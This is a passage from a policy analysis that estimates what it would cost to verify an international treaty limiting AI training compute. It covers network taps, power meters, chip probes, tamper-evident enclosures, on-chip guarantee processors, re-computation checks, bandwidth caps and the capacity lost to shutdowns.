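These results depend on the price of the data center. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts a one-gigawatt data center at $35 billion to $60 billion, which would widen the range for taps among chips to between $70 million and $900 million. The percentages also come from a data center that cost about $47,000 per chip, while the reference case assumes $82,000. If the cost of taps depends on the number of chips and not their price, the low estimate for the reference case falls from $3.3 billion to just under $2 billion. However, newer chips have faster links, which need more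 expensive receivers.

The supply of optical switches could be a tighter limit than money. The reference case needs about 78,000, one for each unit of 256 chips. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast of a little over 50,000 for 2029. Cankaya's worldwide total for switches needed is 390,600, which fits a stock of 100 million chips, not the 15 million given in the text. Cankaya suggests starting with taps on outside traffic, adding taps on storage within months or a year, and phasing in taps on traffic among chips over several years.

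### Links that a splitter can't reach

Chips inside a rack usually communicate over copper cables, because these are cheap and fast at short distances. A splitter can't passively divide an electrical signal as it divides light. One alternative, which only the manufacturer can carry out, is to redesign the rack's switch chips to copy some of the traffic. The other is to insert a device that reads and resends the signal, which adds a delay of at least 60 billionths of a second at every hop. Cankaya expects both to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing, but gives no price.

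The blind spot is serious under a strict treaty. The 72 chips in one rack could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five months, even if they were no faster than H100s. They could exchange all their intermediate results over copper, which taps between racks would not detect. Cankaya expects that a single rack of Nvidia's larger NVL576 design could train what counted as a leading model in early 2026. Google's chips pose a similar problem at a larger scale, because more than 9,000 of them can work together in one group over two-way optical links that are poorly suited to splitters.

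Tapping the chips' own connections would be even harder. Baker and colleagues call it very difficult because these connections carry terabytes per second, compared with about 100 gigabytes per second between servers.

Encryption could make traffic unreadable even where a tap can reach it. Nvidia is developing hardware that encrypts data between chips and hides the keys from everyone, including the operator, who then could not decrypt the recorded traffic for the verifier. Most AI data centers did not encrypt their internal traffic in early 2026, so an agreement could require them to keep it unencrypted.

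### Costs beyond the parts

Cankaya's figures cover materials only. They leave out most of the labor and the physical security needed to stop an operator from routing a cable around the tap. The reference case would need 20 million splitters for the traffic among chips. If a technician takes half an hour to install and test each one, at $100 an hour, installation adds $1 billion to the $2 billion cost of parts. The work would occupy about 5,700 technicians for a year, and each link would be out of service while they worked on it.

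The taps could also make the network less reliable. A splitter that diverts 10 percent of the light weakens the signal by about half a decibel. Some links have little light to spare, and Cankaya concludes from measurements at Meta's data centers that even this loss would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips.

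Taps also wear out and become obsolete. In the reference case, taps on the traffic among chips would cost $1.1 billion to $8.6 billion a year, assuming they last four years, like the servers around them, and yearly maintenance costs 10 percent of the purchase price. The upper figure is 45 times the cost of quarterly inspections.

Storing the samples could cost more than collecting them. A hash is useful only if the operator can reproduce the data exactly, which is difficult for intermediate results, so the tap may have to store the data instead of a hash. At 20 gigabits per second, one tap would fill 216 terabytes a day. At the drive price that Cankaya and colleagues use, storing a week of data would cost about €27,000, roughly as much as the tap, and storing a year of data would cost €1.4 million, more than a tenth of the price of the chips and everything around them. The verifier would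 have to check samples quickly and delete them, or take far fewer.

The cost of trusted manufacture is the hardest of these to estimate. Cankaya calls a supply chain for processors that rival states could both trust "a monumental logistical challenge". Letting each side watch the other's devices avoids most of that challenge, but it requires duplicate equipment and a guard on every shipment. Inspectors would also have to take some devices apart to check them, and replace those they destroy.

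### Power meters

Training also shows up in a data center's electricity use. The chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering customers' questions normally produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a meter clamped to a building's supply cable could detect the difference.

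The method needs only a fairly basic meter, one that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that operators made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise tested kept 13 percent of runs undetected for a whole day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

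Kimpson and colleagues give no price for the meter. If each site needed 20 secure meters at $10,000 each, meters for the 200 sites would cost $40 million, a quarter of the upper limit for outside taps. The low cost is attractive, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center. A large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm of the power draw, and the verifier would then need meters closer to the chips. A meter also can't reliably show how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showing that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's capacity.

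Measuring each chip separately gives more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They warn that such probes require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to record permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with probes on 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, but even a hundredth as many alarms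 would be far too many for inspectors to investigate.

Neither experiment included a price per chip. In the reference case, every $100 per chip adds $2 billion, so fitting probes to all the chips could easily cost as much as tapping the traffic among them. Production equipment could probably be simpler than the laboratory version, since Gargiulo and Kulp's method worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings. Probes on a random 1 percent of the chips would cost $20 million for every $100 per probe, but an operator who could see which chips had probes would run forbidden work on the others.

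### Cameras and enclosures

The IAEA already uses cameras built for places where the host might interfere with them. They have tamper-indicating housings, long-lasting batteries in case the power fails, and three layers of cryptographic protection for the images. With one camera for every ten racks and a few at the doors, the reference case would need about 150 per site, or 30,000 in all, which is about twenty times as many as the IAEA has. At an assumed $10,000 each, including the housing and installation, they would cost $300 million.

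Tamper-evident enclosures would show whether anyone had opened a server or rack to bypass the monitoring. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could add the enclosures to existing data centers within one to three years. At $400,000 per person-year, this work would cost $800,000 to $4 million.

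Making the enclosures would cost much more than designing them. The reference case has about 280,000 racks, so every $1,000 per rack adds $280 million. Heat is the main technical difficulty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary computing hardware, and an enclosure has to let that heat escape without creating an opening for tampering. As with seals on racks, someone would have to watch whenever technicians opened an enclosure for repairs.

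## Verification features built into chips and the cost of developing them

Taps, probes and enclosures monitor a chip from outside. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to the chip that reports on its use or limits it, so it can work directly with the chip's data and code. Its cost has two parts:

cost per chip = development cost ÷ number of chips + manufacturing cost per chip

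Development is a one-time cost, so a $100 million program adds $1,000 per chip if 100,000 chips use the resulting features, but $5 if 20 million do.

### Security features that chips already have

Some features useful for verification are already common because they protect data centers from hackers. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Attestation lets a chip prove to an outsider that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing creates a protected area in the processor and uses attestation to prove which code runs there. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes these technologies as a patchwork that could grow to cover a whole data center, given more research and precise standards.

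*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a verifier could use features built into chips to check a record of training. Secret keys in the hardware sign a record of the software that the machine loads at startup, and a temporary key signs any code and data it loads later. The operator gives an auditor the full logs, and the auditor checks that they match the signatures.

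Verification features add almost no hardware cost if the chips already have them, but they are weak against an operator who controls the building. An attacker can disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, and some chips will then accept false firmware. In April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The operator can also run other software outside the protected area, so the verifier still has to account for the rest of the chip's time.

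A rival state also has to trust the company that designed the chip. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to leave the smallest margin of error of the methods they studied, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. One remedy, which still requires research, would be to scan finished chips and compare them with a published design. If the scan destroys the chip, a sample of 300 H100s would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. The same number of small security processors at $10 each would cost $3,000, which is one reason to put the verification features in a separate processor.

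### A second processor that checks the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a proposed verification feature for AI chips. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work complies with a set of rules. Both sit inside a secure enclosure that either shows evidence of tampering or permanently disables the chip when someone tries to tamper with them. The processor issues a signed certificate of compliance, so the operator does not have to show anyone its code or models.

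Petrie and Aarne favor a version in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the FlexHEG hardware, which they call an interlock. They think outside developers could most easily build it into the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. Operators can already replace some of these cards with another manufacturer's, and the design requires little trust in the AI chip.

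To enforce a compute threshold, the interlocks would count operations across the whole cluster. The operator first cuts the power to clear the chips' memory, and each interlock sets its counter to zero. Whenever one chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log of how many operations each chip has contributed. The receiving interlock merges the log with its own, keeping the higher number for each chip.

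Keeping a separate log entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total on the first chip would show 5,000 operations because it would count the first 2,000 twice, while the separate entries add up to the correct 3,000. The log for a million chips takes only about 30 megabytes.

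An interlock could halt a job at the limit, but the operator might save the partly trained model and continue it as a "new" job. A compulsory delay between jobs would slow this down. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per job and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten jobs and more than two years.

### The cost of development

Petrie and Aarne outline a development program for a third party with $10 million to $100 million to spend. They estimate the labor for each of the program's four projects but don't explain how they chose the budget range. The table prices this labor at $400,000 per person-year, the same rate used for inspectors.

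| Project | Person-years | Labor cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | $0.8–4 million |
| Guarantee processor, including a survey of existing parts | 12–44 | $4.8–17.6 million |
| Reliable record of each chip's computations | 24 | $9.6 million |
| Automatic checks of that record | 14 or more | $5.6 million or more |
| **Total** | **52–92 or more** | **$21–37 million or more** |

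At this rate, $10 million would cover only about half of the lowest labor estimate. The top of the range leaves room for test chips, AI hardware and professional attackers, which the labor estimates probably don't include. Even the top of the range doesn't cover an enclosure that could stop a government from openly breaking in and using the chips. Petrie and Aarne treat that as a possible separate project and don't estimate its cost.

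They expect deployment within two to four years if the parts are easy to add to modern hardware, and otherwise only when chip designers include them in new products. Either way, some of the design cost would recur as chips change. If five families of chips each needed $50 million of new integration work every two years, the total would be $125 million a year.

### The cost per chip

Petrie and Aarne give no price per chip, but they roughly guess how large a cost increase operators would tolerate: 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires the hardware, and 20 percent if leaders strongly support it. With assets of $82,000 per chip in the reference case, these increases equal $820 to $1,640, $4,100, and $16,400. These amounts are limits on what developers could afford to build, and the parts might cost much less.

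The next table shows what three assumed prices would mean for the reference case. They are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumed cost per chip | 20 million chips | Share of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $200 million | 0.02% |
| $100 | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | $20 billion | 1.8% |

A small security block on a chip that the manufacturer is already making might cost $10, and a simple separate processor might cost $100. A new network card and an enclosure with its own sensors could plausibly cost $1,000.

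The technical requirements allow a rough estimate of what a full FlexHEG might cost. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which takes about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power. They estimate that encrypting the traffic between an H100 and the wider network would take about another 0.5 percent. If the hardware for both tasks added the same 1 percent to the $56,000 of computing equipment per chip, it would cost $560 per chip, or $11.2 billion for the reference case. Circuits designed for encryption could cost much less, but the estimate leaves out the enclosure.

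Repairs could make the enclosure more expensive than the electronics. Ideally nobody would open the enclosure once it is sealed, but chips fail, so Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside. One spare for every 20 working chips would add 1 million chips, worth $56 billion, to the reference case. Operators would recover part of this cost by buying fewer replacements later.

Strong enclosures already exist for small security devices. In April 2025, four products from IBM and a company called Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the main American standard. Developers would have to adapt such enclosures to AI chips that give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne think that governments could probably break even the best current enclosures, and that the cost of breaking each additional device is hard to estimate. If it were $10,000, a government could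 spend $10 million to break the enclosures on 1,000 H100s, enough to complete a forbidden run in about twelve days.

### Chips already installed

Features designed into new chips don't improve the millions of chips already in data centers. A firmware update is the cheapest way to improve those, but the manufacturer must sign it, and it doesn't fix the chip's physical weaknesses. Adding a device or replacing the network card gives better protection. If this takes as long per chip as installing a network tap, installation would add another $1 billion in the reference case, plus the cost of guarding the new parts in transit to 200 sites.

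Some chips may be too insecure for either method. Baker and colleagues warn that operators might have to replace them, which would cost far more than any of the features above. Replacing 5 percent of the chips in the reference case, along with the equipment around them, would cost another $56 billion. An agreement could instead allow insecure chips to keep running, monitored by network taps and inspections, until they wear out.

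Waiting for chips to be replaced on their normal schedule is cheaper but slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the verification hardware to all leading chip designs. Based on Epoch AI's analysis of past Nvidia generations, the older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for developing the most advanced models. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between the summer of 2030 and late 2034 if manufacturers started in December 2026.

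That estimate depends on rapid growth in computing power. If the number of chips kept doubling every nine months, the 20 million older ones would be 6 percent of the total after three years, even if none had been scrapped. If a treaty stopped this growth, the older chips' share would fall only as operators replaced them. With a constant 20 million chips and a five-year working life, operators would replace 4 million a year, and full coverage would take five years from the first delivery. Design would take one to four years before that, so a program that started in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2032 and the end of 2035.

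Older chips would remain useful for forbidden work much longer under a strict treaty. Chips too old to help train the world's best model can still help train one using 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier would have to monitor them or witness their destruction.

### Racks, testbeds and people

Developers need modern AI hardware that they are free to take apart. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called access to such hardware a major bottleneck. IFP put the price of a single advanced server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at over $3 million. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

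One such cluster could therefore cost as much as all the labor in the FlexHEG program. IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate hardware to shared testbeds, which would spread the cost over several research teams. It also proposes a competition in which each team runs a cluster of under 1 megawatt. Teams would win prizes for cheating on mock agreements undetected or for catching other teams cheating. At the reference case's prices, computing equipment costs $28 million per megawatt, so equipment for five 1-megawatt clusters would cost $140 million. After the testbeds, IFP would build a complete data center with verification equipment to find out whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

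There are also very few people to do the work. Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, by what IFP calls an optimistic measure. Employing them at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. The 52 to 92 person-years in the FlexHEG program would occupy all of them for one to two years, leaving nobody to work on network taps or power meters. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May, but the meeting covered a broader subject, and many of them probably work mostly on other things.

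Little of the actual funding is easy to trace. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the three-part study that includes Petrie and Aarne's report, but the report doesn't state what ARIA paid. In the United States, IFP found no organization responsible for making sure the technology would be ready if governments needed it. IFP recommends new programs at the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main center for AI testing, but that money would pay for much more than verification.

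Lucid Computing, a fifteen-person company that sells cryptographic proof of where an AI model runs, closed a $13 million funding round with private investors in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). If each employee costs $400,000 a year, the money would last just over two years. Commercial demand could pay for better attestation, and Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware to protect their models from theft. A treaty budget would then need to cover only the additional work needed to convince a rival government.

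### Spending before the rules are known

The best reason to start early is that a larger budget later can't make up for all the lost time. A government that first asked for built-in features in 2029 could hire more engineers, but it would still have to wait for new chip designs and for operators to replace old chips. Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest data center projects. That date now looks unrealistic, since IFP wrote in August 2026 that most promising verification technologies had not yet become working prototypes.

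IFP expects that without such technology, governments wanting a reliable agreement would need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centers down. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, likewise argues that a treaty would be less costly and more likely if the tools were closer to ready.

Nobody knows, however, what a future agreement would require. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification, which Amodo and others are developing, establishes that chips only run permitted models, and would support a complete pause in training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits. It is probably harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against relying mostly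 on inference-only verification. A chip feature designed only for a pause could be useless under an agreement that allows training up to 10^26 FLOP.

Other methods could also make chip features unnecessary. Kimpson's current probe works without any change to the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances in cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and says such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

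FlexHEG is supposed to accept updates so that it can enforce rules that aren't known yet. Each guarantee processor would install new rules only if enough of the named parties had signed them. But whoever controls the signatures could restrict everyone's chips. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum level of performance that no update could take away. If attackers found a flaw in that minimum version, though, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

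Suppose a feature costs $100 per chip when built into new chips and $1,000 per chip when added later. In the reference case, building it into all new chips for two years would cost $800 million for 8 million chips. If a treaty later required the feature, adding it to those same chips would cost $8 billion. Building it in early therefore saves money on average only if there is more than a 10 percent chance that governments reach an agreement that uses the feature.

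If an agreement has a 30 percent chance of being reached and the feature has a 20 percent chance of suiting it, the combined chance is 6 percent, and waiting is better. If updates raise the chance of a good fit to 50 percent, the combined chance rises to 15 percent, and building early is better. These numbers are all assumed, but they show why the ability to update the feature could be worth paying for.

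The objection is much weaker against research. Even a $100 million program costs an eighth as much as two years of the $100 feature, and many of its results would be useful under almost any rules. Engineers can test enclosures, set standards for attestation and have attackers try to break prototypes before diplomats choose a compute threshold. They could also begin with a cheap study, recommended by Petrie and Aarne, of how often AI chips need maintenance and how far operators could reduce it. A permanently sealed enclosure won't work under any treaty if technicians have to open the racks every few weeks.

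## Computing capacity lost to checks, restrictions and shutdowns

Verification requires staff and equipment, and it also reduces usable computing capacity through re-computation checks, security features that slow processing, limits on the links between chips, and shutdowns.

### The price of lost capacity

A simple way to price lost capacity is to spread the cost of the data centers over their working lives. About two-thirds of the $1.64 trillion in the reference case is computing equipment, which might last five years. The buildings and power equipment might last twenty:

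$1.64 trillion × (2/3 ÷ 5 + 1/3 ÷ 20) = $246 billion a year

Each 1 percent of capacity lost is therefore worth about $2.5 billion a year, and an hour on one chip about $1.40. These figures exclude financing and electricity. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for all 40 gigawatts would cost another $25 billion a year. Operators avoid the electricity cost of a chip that is switched off, but still pay most of it for a chip that runs slowly.

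Market prices can be much higher. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes that an hour on one of Nvidia's GB200 chips initially rents for $10 and that operators sell 70 percent of the hours. It estimates that a new 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, 1 percent of the reference case would earn up to $9.6 billion a year. But this rate applies to new chips when supply is tight, and the site's revenue could fall to tens of millions of dollars a month before the operator replaces the chips. For a mix of older and newer chips, the $246 billion is a safer basis, though it probably understates the loss while chips are scarce.

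### Re-running declared work

For re-computation checks, the verifier picks some of the operator's work records at random, and a secured cluster repeats the work. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

As with missing chips, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record if 1 percent of records are false. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance falls to 26 percent.

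The formula does not include the total number of records, so a site with a billion records needs no more checks than a site with a million. The verifier still has to sample each site separately. A single sample of 300 records drawn from all 200 sites could easily miss a site that falsified a tenth of its records, because the falsified records would be only 0.05 percent of the total.

The cost therefore depends on how much work each check repeats. The table assumes 300 checks a month at every site, each run once, at $1.40 per chip-hour.

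| Work covered by each record | Chip-hours per site per month | Share of the site's capacity | Cost per year, 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for one second | 0.08 | almost nothing | under $1,000 |
| One chip for one hour | 300 | 0.0004% | $1 million |
| 256 chips for one hour | 76,800 | 0.1% | $259 million |
| 256 chips for one day | 1.8 million | 2.5% | $6.2 billion |

One chip-second is enough to repeat a typical answer to a customer, so checks on inference can use very little computing capacity. Training is harder to cut into small pieces, because each step starts from the result of the one before. The operator has to save a snapshot of the model at the start of every piece the verifier might check. For a model of 812 gigabytes, hourly snapshots for a month would fill about 585 terabytes. The hard drives would cost roughly $12,000 at the price Cankaya and colleagues used for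 storing network traffic. Real snapshots are several times larger because they also contain the training software's working data, but storing them would still cost much less than repeating whole days of training.

The secured cluster adds a fixed cost. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes at least three small clusters inside each data center, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three repeat the work, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. This triples the computing in the table. The draft suggests that three server racks might be enough. At $3 million per rack, three racks at each of the 200 sites would cost $1.8 billion, or $360 million a year over five years. One rack of 72 chips provides about 52,600 chip-hours a month, enough for the first two rows of the table but not the third.

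The verifier may not trust the operator's type of chip even in its own cluster, since the manufacturer could have hidden a flaw in it. The verifier could instead emulate the chip in software on trusted hardware, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing. That would raise the cost from $1 million to $10 billion a year if each record covers one chip-hour, or to about $3 million a year if each covers one chip-second.

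Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for secured clusters. The working draft bases its estimate on zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. If an operator with 200,000 chips set aside 100 for proofs, those chips could produce proofs for about 11,000 answers a day. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.028 percent of the answers were false. If zkLLM's trend continued, each proof for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long, so the same assurance would need 1,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the fleet.

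### When the second result doesn't match

The sampling formula assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If only half of those checks did, the verifier would need about 600 checks instead of 300. Honest records can also fail a check. At 300 checks per site each month, the 200 sites would have 60,000 checks. If one honest record in a thousand failed, the verifier would have 60 false alarms a month to investigate.

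Such failures can come from rounding differences, which depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. To repeat an answer exactly, the secured cluster needs a record of the type of chip, the model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference, and logging it takes a single integer. Baker and colleagues also think operators could control the randomness of inference with little overhead.

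A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact repetition would require operators to freeze their whole software stack, which would slow down honest work too. The draft's author replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. That distinction seems fair, since there is much less evidence of repeatable results for large training runs.

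If exact repetition is impossible, the verifier has to decide how much difference between outputs to accept. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) tests a system that compares the meaning of two outputs instead of their exact text. Extra checks won't catch a false record that falls within the tolerance, because it will pass every time, but a stricter tolerance produces more false alarms.

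Re-computation also can't reveal work that the operator never recorded. To find such work, the verifier has to compare the recorded computing with the total the chips could have done. This is easier for inference than for training, because chips in training often calculate the same intermediate result twice when fetching it from memory would take longer. Baker and colleagues mention a rule against such repetition, which would make the accounts more precise but carry "substantial efficiency costs for training" that they don't estimate.

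Another way to look for unrecorded work is to overwrite a machine's memory with random data and then request samples of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. According to the working draft, this check takes tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. A 30-minute check each month would use 0.07 percent of capacity, or about $170 million a year in the reference case. If the check included the drives and took six hours, it would cost $2 billion a year.

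### Slower processing under security features

Confidential computing has the best recent measurements of any security feature that chips already have. It slows work mainly because it encrypts the data and commands that move in and out of the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with the feature on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they report bad results as well as good ones. The last column shows what each loss would cost if it applied to the entire reference case.

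| Work | Capacity lost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, improved software | under 1% | under $2.5 billion |
| Inference on four chips | about 1.5% | $3.7 billion |
| Inference on eight chips | about 3% | $7.4 billion |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% | $25–32 billion |
| Inference on one chip, standard software | 34–39% | $85–96 billion |

The large loss in the last row comes from the chip sitting idle. Normally, the software copies each token out of the chip while the chip works on the next one. With confidential computing on, standard software has to finish the encrypted copy before the chip starts the next one. Modified software restores the overlap and removes almost all of the loss.

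Better software helps less with training because the chips constantly exchange results, and the machine has to encrypt all of that traffic. The encrypted links carried about 10 percent less data per second in typical group exchanges. The same slowdown affects inference when several chips read a long question and write a short answer. The eight-chip setup lost about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens, but only about 1 percent in a single run with 2,048 tokens. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a similar pattern on Nvidia's previous generation of chips, which stayed close to full speed on heavy calculation and slowed down when they moved a lot of data.

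If half of the computing capacity in the reference case trained models with a 12 percent loss and the other half served customers with a 2 percent loss, the average loss would be 7 percent, or $17 billion a year. Large training runs could lose more, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure encrypted traffic between machines. Treaty limits on training would lower the average loss. Operators that already use confidential computing to protect their customers' data would lose no additional capacity. An agreement also might not need confidential computing at every site, especially because encrypted links would prevent network taps from reading the traffic among chips.

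### Limits on the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart base their example of bandwidth limits on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. During training, each group must send 812 gigabytes of proposed changes to the model every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second, and receive as much. A group that answers questions needs at most 85 kilobytes per second for text, about 1.5 million times less.

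Newer training methods narrow this gap. Groups can train separately for a hundred steps before exchanging results, and can compress those results about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training might then need only 13 megabytes per second. Their cap of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would make even this training about a hundred times slower.

The cap already looks too low for efficient inference. In Cankaya's estimate for network taps, which used figures from DeepSeek, 256 chips produce 385,000 tokens a second. At the 17 bits per token that Scher and Thiergart assume, a group of 128 chips would need about 410 kilobytes per second, so the cap would cut its output by more than two-thirds. Compressing the text would probably solve this. Otherwise, the verifier could raise the cap to 500 kilobytes per second, but that would slow forbidden training by a factor of 26 instead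 of 100.

At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing occasional fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. If each transfer took a group out of service for ten minutes, the loss would be 0.35 percent of capacity, or about $850 million a year. An operator could also use these transfers to combine the results of forbidden training, but each group would have to train alone for almost 28,000 steps between transfers. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite used at most 500 steps, on small models.

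Under a strict treaty, a single group of chips may be powerful enough to exceed the limit on its own. A group of 128 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months without any outside link. The same group would need 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so bandwidth limits work much better with a looser threshold. Bandwidth limits would also be less useful if developers spent most of a model's training budget on generating synthetic data, because generating data is a form of inference.

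If images and video made up 5 percent of the work in the reference case and the slow links forced that work to stop, the loss would be $12 billion a year. Scher and Thiergart suggest exempting some groups of chips and supervising them more closely, which would replace most of this loss with a smaller bill for inspections.

### Chips that have to stay off

The MIRI draft would require chips that can't be verified to be shut down. If this rule applied to 10 percent of the reference case, it would cost about $25 billion a year, minus $2.5 billion in saved electricity.

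Some of this capacity is lost because of the limit itself rather than because of verification. If an idle chip would run once the verifier could see perfectly what it was doing, then poor verification is the reason it is idle. But a chip whose only profitable use is forbidden training would stay idle even with better monitoring, because the limit rules out that use.

Suppose 5 million of the 20 million chips are off, at a cost of $61.5 billion a year. If perfect checks would allow 3 million of them to do permitted work, and the other 2 million would still have nothing worthwhile to do, then $36.9 billion is the cost of verification and $24.6 billion is the cost of the limit. Slow links are meant to stop forbidden training runs, but if they also stop work that the treaty allows, such as video generation or a small training run, that lost work is also a cost of verification.

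The parties would argue about how much of the lost capacity was due to imperfect checks, because nobody can observe how much computing perfect checks would have allowed. Operators seeking compensation would have a reason to blame the inspectors for every idle chip.

Large estimates of shutdown costs may be too high, because idle training chips could run inference for customers instead. Data centers already work somewhat like this, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their model that chips move from training to inference as they age. To be sure that the chips had stopped training, the verifier would need to confirm that they were running only inference. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo lists this among the claims it wants to make provable.

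The reply is strong as long as there are enough customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. If every company divided its computing this way and moved the research share to customers, the supply available to them would more than quadruple. Prices would fall, perhaps so far that some older chips no longer earned enough to pay for their electricity. Operators would then switch those chips off voluntarily, which would be a cost of the limit, partly offset by the benefit to customers of cheaper AI.

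A better monitoring method that returned 1 percent of the chips to useful work would save up to $2.5 billion a year, 25 times the $100 million at the top of the cost range for the FlexHEG development program.

Some chips would also be out of service temporarily because they would have to move to a declared site. If half of the chips in the reference case moved and each was out of service for 30 days, the one-time loss would be about $10 billion. This counts as a verification cost because the chips would be moved to make them easier to check.

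### Why a delay costs less than a shutdown

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs its owner $543 million. This is about 5.5 percent of the site's life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion, meaning what all its future income is worth today after costs. Their model covers twelve years of operation, adds a value for the years after that, and replaces the chips every four years. It discounts future money by 6 percent a year, which explains most of the result:

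$10 billion − $10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $566 million

The loss from a year's delay is fairly small because the owner's spending is postponed along with the income. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so the owner also buys them later. In a shutdown, the owner has already paid for the chips, and they lose value as newer ones come onto the market. A new site that closed for a year at its initial earnings of nearly $200 million a month would lose up to $2.4 billion in revenue, more than four times the cost of the delay, and save only about $60 million in electricity.

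Shutting down the same site for a year would cost $615 million, calculated by the method behind the $246 billion figure. The result is close to Carnegie's figure for a delay only by coincidence. It is one year's share of what the site cost to build and equip, and excludes the profit the owner expected to make, so it is a low estimate for a new site, though it may be too high for one full of old chips.

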